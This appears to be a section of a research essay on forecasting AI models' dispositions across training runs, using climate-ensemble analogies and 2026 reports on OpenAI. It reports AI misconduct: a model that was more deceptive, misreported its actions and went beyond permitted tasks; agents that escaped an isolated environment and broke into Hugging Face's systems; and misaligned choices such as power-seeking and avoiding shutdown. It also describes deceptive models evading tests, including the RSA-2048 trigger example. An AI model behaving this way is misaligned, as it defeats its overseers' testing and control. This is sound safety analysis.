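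### Reusing recipes and selecting models

If the recipe forces a disposition, a developer can learn a good deal about the recipe by testing one model. The developer can reuse a good recipe, and another company that copies it should get the same disposition. A bad recipe will fail every time, so the developer has to change the data, the objective or the training method rather than pay for another run with a new seed.

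If the disposition depends on the run, a developer can train several models and keep the best. But a long safe record is then evidence about only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the model from scratch, even with the same recipe, has to test the new one from the beginning. The refusal experiments suggest that the developer would have to choose among pretraining runs, which are expensive, because changing only the post-training seed hardly altered which requests a model refused.

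Selection is also only as good as the test. Let b be the share of runs that produce a bad model and d the probability that the test detects one. If every good model passes, the share of bad models among those that pass is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)].

If half the runs are bad and the test detects 80% of bad models, one in six models that pass is bad. If the test detects none, half the models that pass are bad, however many the developer trains. If the recipe always produces bad models, every model that passes is bad, and a developer who trains ten and uses the 80% test still has an 89% chance that at least one passes. Anyone who reruns a recipe until a model passes should therefore treat the earlier failures as evidence against the recipe.

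Even a perfect test can't find a good model if training almost never produces one. Choosing one model out of ten supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of selection. If a good model is ten bits unlikely, meaning that about 1 run in 1,000 produces one, a developer would need about 1,000 runs to expect one. At 10,000 bits, it would take more runs than any developer could do.

A deceptively aligned model is the worst case for testing, because its goal gives it a reason to pass. Testers can set traps in which misbehaviour looks safe to the model, and Hubinger expected these to catch some early deceptive models. He warned against simply training a caught model until it stops misbehaving. That training could remove the deception, but it could also make the model more careful about when to misbehave, which he thought was the smaller change.

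Testers cannot build some traps. One commenter on Hubinger's talk cited an example from the researcher Paul Christiano that involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until someone shows it those factors, which it can check by multiplying them. Testers cannot produce the factors, so this model would pass every test they could run, just as a model that never misbehaves would.

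A developer needs evidence from inside such models to choose between them. Hubinger hoped for tools that could read a model's goal from its weights and internal signals. For high path dependence, he suggested using them early in training, when the model has only crude proxies and has not learned to hide them. The developer could then correct the proxies before deception developed. If path dependence is low, an early correction may not last, because later training leads to the same solution. The developer would have to change the recipe so that training favours a different one.

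## Can a new model's dispositions be forecast before it is trained?

Before paying for a training run, a developer would like to know what dispositions the new model will have. Climate scientists similarly have to forecast how the Earth will respond to greenhouse gases that people have yet to release, and they can't run the real climate in advance.

### Many simulations under the same forcing

Their main tool is the initial-condition large ensemble, which Deser, Lehner and colleagues (2020) describe in *Strength in Numbers*. A team runs one climate model many times with the same future forcing but slightly different starting states. A difference of 10⁻¹⁴ degrees in air temperature is enough to make the simulated weather soon diverge, so a warm decade in one run may be a cool decade in another. Averaging enough runs cancels these chance differences and leaves the change that the forcing produces.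 The spread around the average indicates how far a single future could depart from it.

The number of runs needed depends on the quantity and the region, but it is often between 10 and 100. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1°C, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 0.32°C (1/√10), and the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.1°C. An ensemble made with CESM1, an American climate model, took 21 million processor hours.

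Without such ensembles, researchers can easily mistake chance for a difference between climate models. Deser and colleagues report that chance accounts for about half of the disagreement among standard climate models over the next 50 years in North America and Europe. In *What will the simulations do next?*, Hawkins compares two simulations that use the same climate model and the same emissions. One matches the warming observed in the most recent decade, yet warms more than the other by 2050. Extremes vary even more. In some simulated futures, Dallas breaks its old daily heat records almost continuously from the late 2060s, while in others it goes whole decades without breaking one, even as late as the 2090s.

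How the starting states differ also matters. A tiny change to the air is enough for a study of the weather, but the ocean keeps its initial state for much longer, so Deser and colleagues suggest starting each run with a different ocean when studying sea level or ocean heat. Models that share a pretraining run and differ only in their post-training seed are like simulations that share an ocean. In the refusal experiments, such models refused almost the same requests. An ensemble of them would make a forecast look far more certain than it is, so the developer has to repeat the pretraining too.

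### Dividing up the uncertainty

An ensemble measures only one source of error, internal variability, which is chance variation. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) uses 15 climate models and three emissions scenarios to separate internal variability from two other sources. Model uncertainty is the difference between climate models' responses to the same forcing. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

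Each source's share of the uncertainty depends on the range of the forecast. For average temperature over the next decade, internal variability causes 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. Four decades ahead, disagreement between climate models is the largest source almost everywhere, and nine decades ahead, uncertainty about emissions is the largest over much of the globe. Better science can reduce the disagreement between models at any range, but better measurements of today's ocean can reduce the uncertainty from internal variability only for the next decade or so.

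In a forecast of a new language model, internal variability corresponds to the variation between training runs. Model uncertainty corresponds to error in the forecaster's method, such as a formula that extrapolates from small language models to large ones. Scenario uncertainty corresponds to doubt about which training recipe the developer will use. A developer about to start a run has almost no such doubt, but someone outside the company who wants to predict the models of 2030 has a great deal.

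If these errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose run-to-run spread contributes a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the method 4, and the outsider's uncertainty about the recipe 12. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then √(9 + 16 + 144), or 13 points, for the outsider and √(9 + 16), or 5 points, for the developer. A perfect method would reduce the outsider's figure only to 12.4 points, but it would reduce the developer's to 3. No forecast based only on the recipe can get below 3 points, because the remaining error comes from chance events that have not happened yet.

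### How many runs a forecast needs

In the refusal experiments, a single model's average non-refusal rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from its recipe's average. Chang and colleagues found that averaging three base models, each with one post-training seed, reduces this error to 3.44/√3, or 1.99 points. The averages of the 25 recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two runs of one recipe differ about as much as the averages of two recipes do.

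A developer who compares recipes by training one model on each will therefore often choose the wrong one. In 23.4% of comparisons, the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' averages over all six models. Lorenz warned of the same problem in comparing the weather under two patterns of sea temperature. If weather varies much more within each pattern than between them, the difference between two small samples may be very different from the true one.

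We can estimate how much more runs would help. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the probability of getting two recipes in the wrong order is

arccos(ρ)/π, with ρ = s/√(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the recipes' averages and e is the standard error of each estimate. With s = 3.5 and e = 3.44, this gives 25%, close to the observed figure. With e = 1.99, it gives 16%. Tripling the number of runs would remove only about a third of the wrong choices.

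Forecasting the next run is harder than estimating the average, because the next run will itself deviate from the average by chance. With N earlier runs, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 3.44 × √(1 + 1/N).

| Basis for the forecast | Typical error for the next run |
|---|---|
| The average of all recipes | 4.9 points |
| One earlier run of the same recipe | 4.9 points |
| The midpoint between the two values above | 4.2 points |
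| Three earlier runs of the same recipe | 4.0 points |
| The recipe's exact average | 3.4 points |

One earlier run of a recipe, used alone, predicts a new model's dispositions no better than a forecast that ignores the recipe. Combining that run with results from other recipes does improve the forecast. But these figures apply to ordinary text corpora with the same post-training. A recipe designed to change how often a model refuses would produce results that differ more from those of other recipes, so a single run of it would be much more informative.

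An earlier run is also a poor guide to which attack will work best on the next model. Chang and colleagues tested 91 attack templates, which are ready-made texts that disguise a harmful request. The same template was the most effective against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the weaker one did better on a model from a different run about a quarter of the time.

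Detecting a trait that only some runs acquire takes many more runs. If 10% of runs acquire a trait, the chance that three runs all lack it is 0.9³, or 73%. A developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Three runs without the trait are therefore weak evidence that other runs will lack it. Even if 63% of all runs acquired it, three runs would all lack it about 5% of the time.

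Training this many models is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Madaan and colleagues (2025), who pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each. Every run took about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Twenty-nine such runs would take 435,000 chip-hours, or about 18 days on 1,000 chips. A large company could afford that for a model of this size, but training its largest model 29 times would cost 29 times as much as training it once to sell.

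Climate scientists also have only one real climate, but they can partly make up for the lack of repetition by rearranging the natural fluctuations in the observed record into alternative histories with the same statistics. When Deser and colleagues checked one such method against a climate model, its estimate of the spread in 50-year temperature trends was generally within 20% over land. The method relies on the fluctuations of one decade being much like those of another, and a training run has no such similar periods.

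### Forecasting large models from small ones

An approach that takes less compute is to train small models on several recipes and assume that the recipes will rank in the same order for large models. DataDecide, which supplied the base models for the refusal experiments, tests this assumption. It measures decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs that a small-scale experiment puts in the same order as the average of three larger runs. Guessing would score 50%.

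Ranking training recipes correctly is easier than forecasting a model's disposition. Suppose small models misbehave in 10% of cases with recipe A and 20% with recipe B, while large models misbehave in 40% and 45%. The small models' results give the correct ranking for large models, but a developer who chose A to keep the rate below 15% would get a rate of about 40%. Even a developer who knew the exact averages could not be sure which of two particular models would be better. With the spread in the refusal experiments, the recipe with the better average would still produce the worse model about a quarter of the time.

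Extrapolation may also fail because a formula fitted to data can be wrong outside the range of that data, which is why Lorenz distrusted simple climate models. Some of these models used the Earth's average temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects, with a formula fitted to observations. All the standard observations came from an interglacial period, so he advised caution in using such models to study ice ages.

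The same can happen with a formula fitted to small language models. Suppose the true rate of some misbehaviour, in per cent, is 5 + 0.05 × (billions of weights). The rate is 5.005% at 100 million weights and 5.05% at a billion. With 1,000 responses per model, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so the developer can't detect the difference and expects the rate to stay at about 5%. But it is 10% at 100 billion weights and 55% at a trillion. Real behaviours can also change with size in ways that can't be seen in small models. Training on insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

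Lorenz suggested using climate models of intermediate size. Halving the horizontal resolution could make a simulation about ten times faster, but a coarse grid made storms unrealistically weak, so he proposed using the detailed models to calibrate the coarse ones. A developer could likewise train small and large models on the same past recipes, measure how their dispositions differ, and use that difference to correct predictions from the next small model. The correction would be reliable only if the next recipe resembled the past ones. A new form of reinforcement learning could invalidate it, just as an ice age could invalidate the formula for reflected sunlight.

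OpenAI has used small runs in this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it used "smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behavior". These runs can expose faults that the large model would share, but they give much weaker evidence about faults that appear only at the larger size or only in some runs.

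### When a single failure matters

Even an accurate forecast of a model's average behavior may not be enough. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million responses. A test of 1,000 responses would turn up no harmful answers 99.9% of the time, but the model would give about 1,000 of them in a billion responses.

The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across queries. If every query has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, nobody can obtain one reliably. If one query in 1,000 always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average is the same, but anyone who finds such a query can get a harmful answer every time they use it.

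Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict the worst cases from a small test. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour. A query may fail every time in an ordinary test and still have a p of one in 10,000, which repeated sampling or the model's own token probabilities can reveal. They convert p into a score,

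ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along an approximately straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. The worst query in n should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. If it is 10 for the worst query in 100 (p = 0.005%) and 5 for the worst in 1,000 (0.7%), it should be 2.5 for the worst in 10,000 (8%) and 1.25 for the worst in 100,000 (29%). A test of 1,000 queries in which even the worst almost always failed could therefore be used to predict that the worst in 100,000 would work more than a quarter of the time.

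The researchers tested the method on versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, with 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates, which make a model seem safer than it is, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

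The method also worked for misaligned choices, such as options that would increase the model's power or keep it from being switched off. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a particular job. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability of that choice was off by 14 percentage points on average. But the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently on a real task.

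The forecasts assume that later queries resemble those in the test, but attackers change their queries when a model refuses. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives. Above all, making the forecasts requires sampling responses from a model that has already been trained.

To forecast a model's worst cases before it is trained, a developer would have to assume that the worst cases of an earlier run carry over. The refusal experiments suggest that individual cases carry over only partly. When a request got past one model at least nine times in ten, it did the same to a second model from the same pretraining run 75% of the time, and to a model from another run of the recipe 61% of the time. The slope and height of the fitted line might carry over better than the particular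 requests, because two runs could have equally bad worst cases that involve different requests. Researchers could test this by fitting the line separately to several runs of one recipe. Even if the line did carry over, a developer could not use it to predict a trait that the earlier run had not acquired at all.

### What OpenAI learns during and after training

OpenAI's recent practice relies heavily on testing models as they develop. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and says that "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability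 makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Engineers rely partly on knowledge of earlier aircraft to argue that a new one is safe, but knowledge of earlier AI models is less useful if each new model can behave in new ways.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Some of them change the forcing, in that developers should remove flawed tasks from the training data and adjust the scoring to penalize models that exploit a task's weaknesses. Others require examining the particular run. Developers should track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and use saved versions of the model to look for ways out of its isolated computing environment. Developers need these checks on the run because even good training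 data and scoring may still produce an unexpected model.

Anyone who had forecast that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra would be as honest as its predecessor would have been wrong. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after testing the trained model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

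These results don't show whether the recipe or the particular run caused the overstepping. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Another run of the same recipe would probably have the same fault if rewarding persistence caused it, but might not if chance played a large part. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. It could do so by repeating the last stage of training with new seeds, although this would miss any effect of the pretraining run.

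By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. During training, when the company is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These precautions don't require an accurate forecast, since a secure environment limits what a model can do whatever its dispositions are. But they still have to work on the model that training produces. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped such an environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that isolation alone was not enough.
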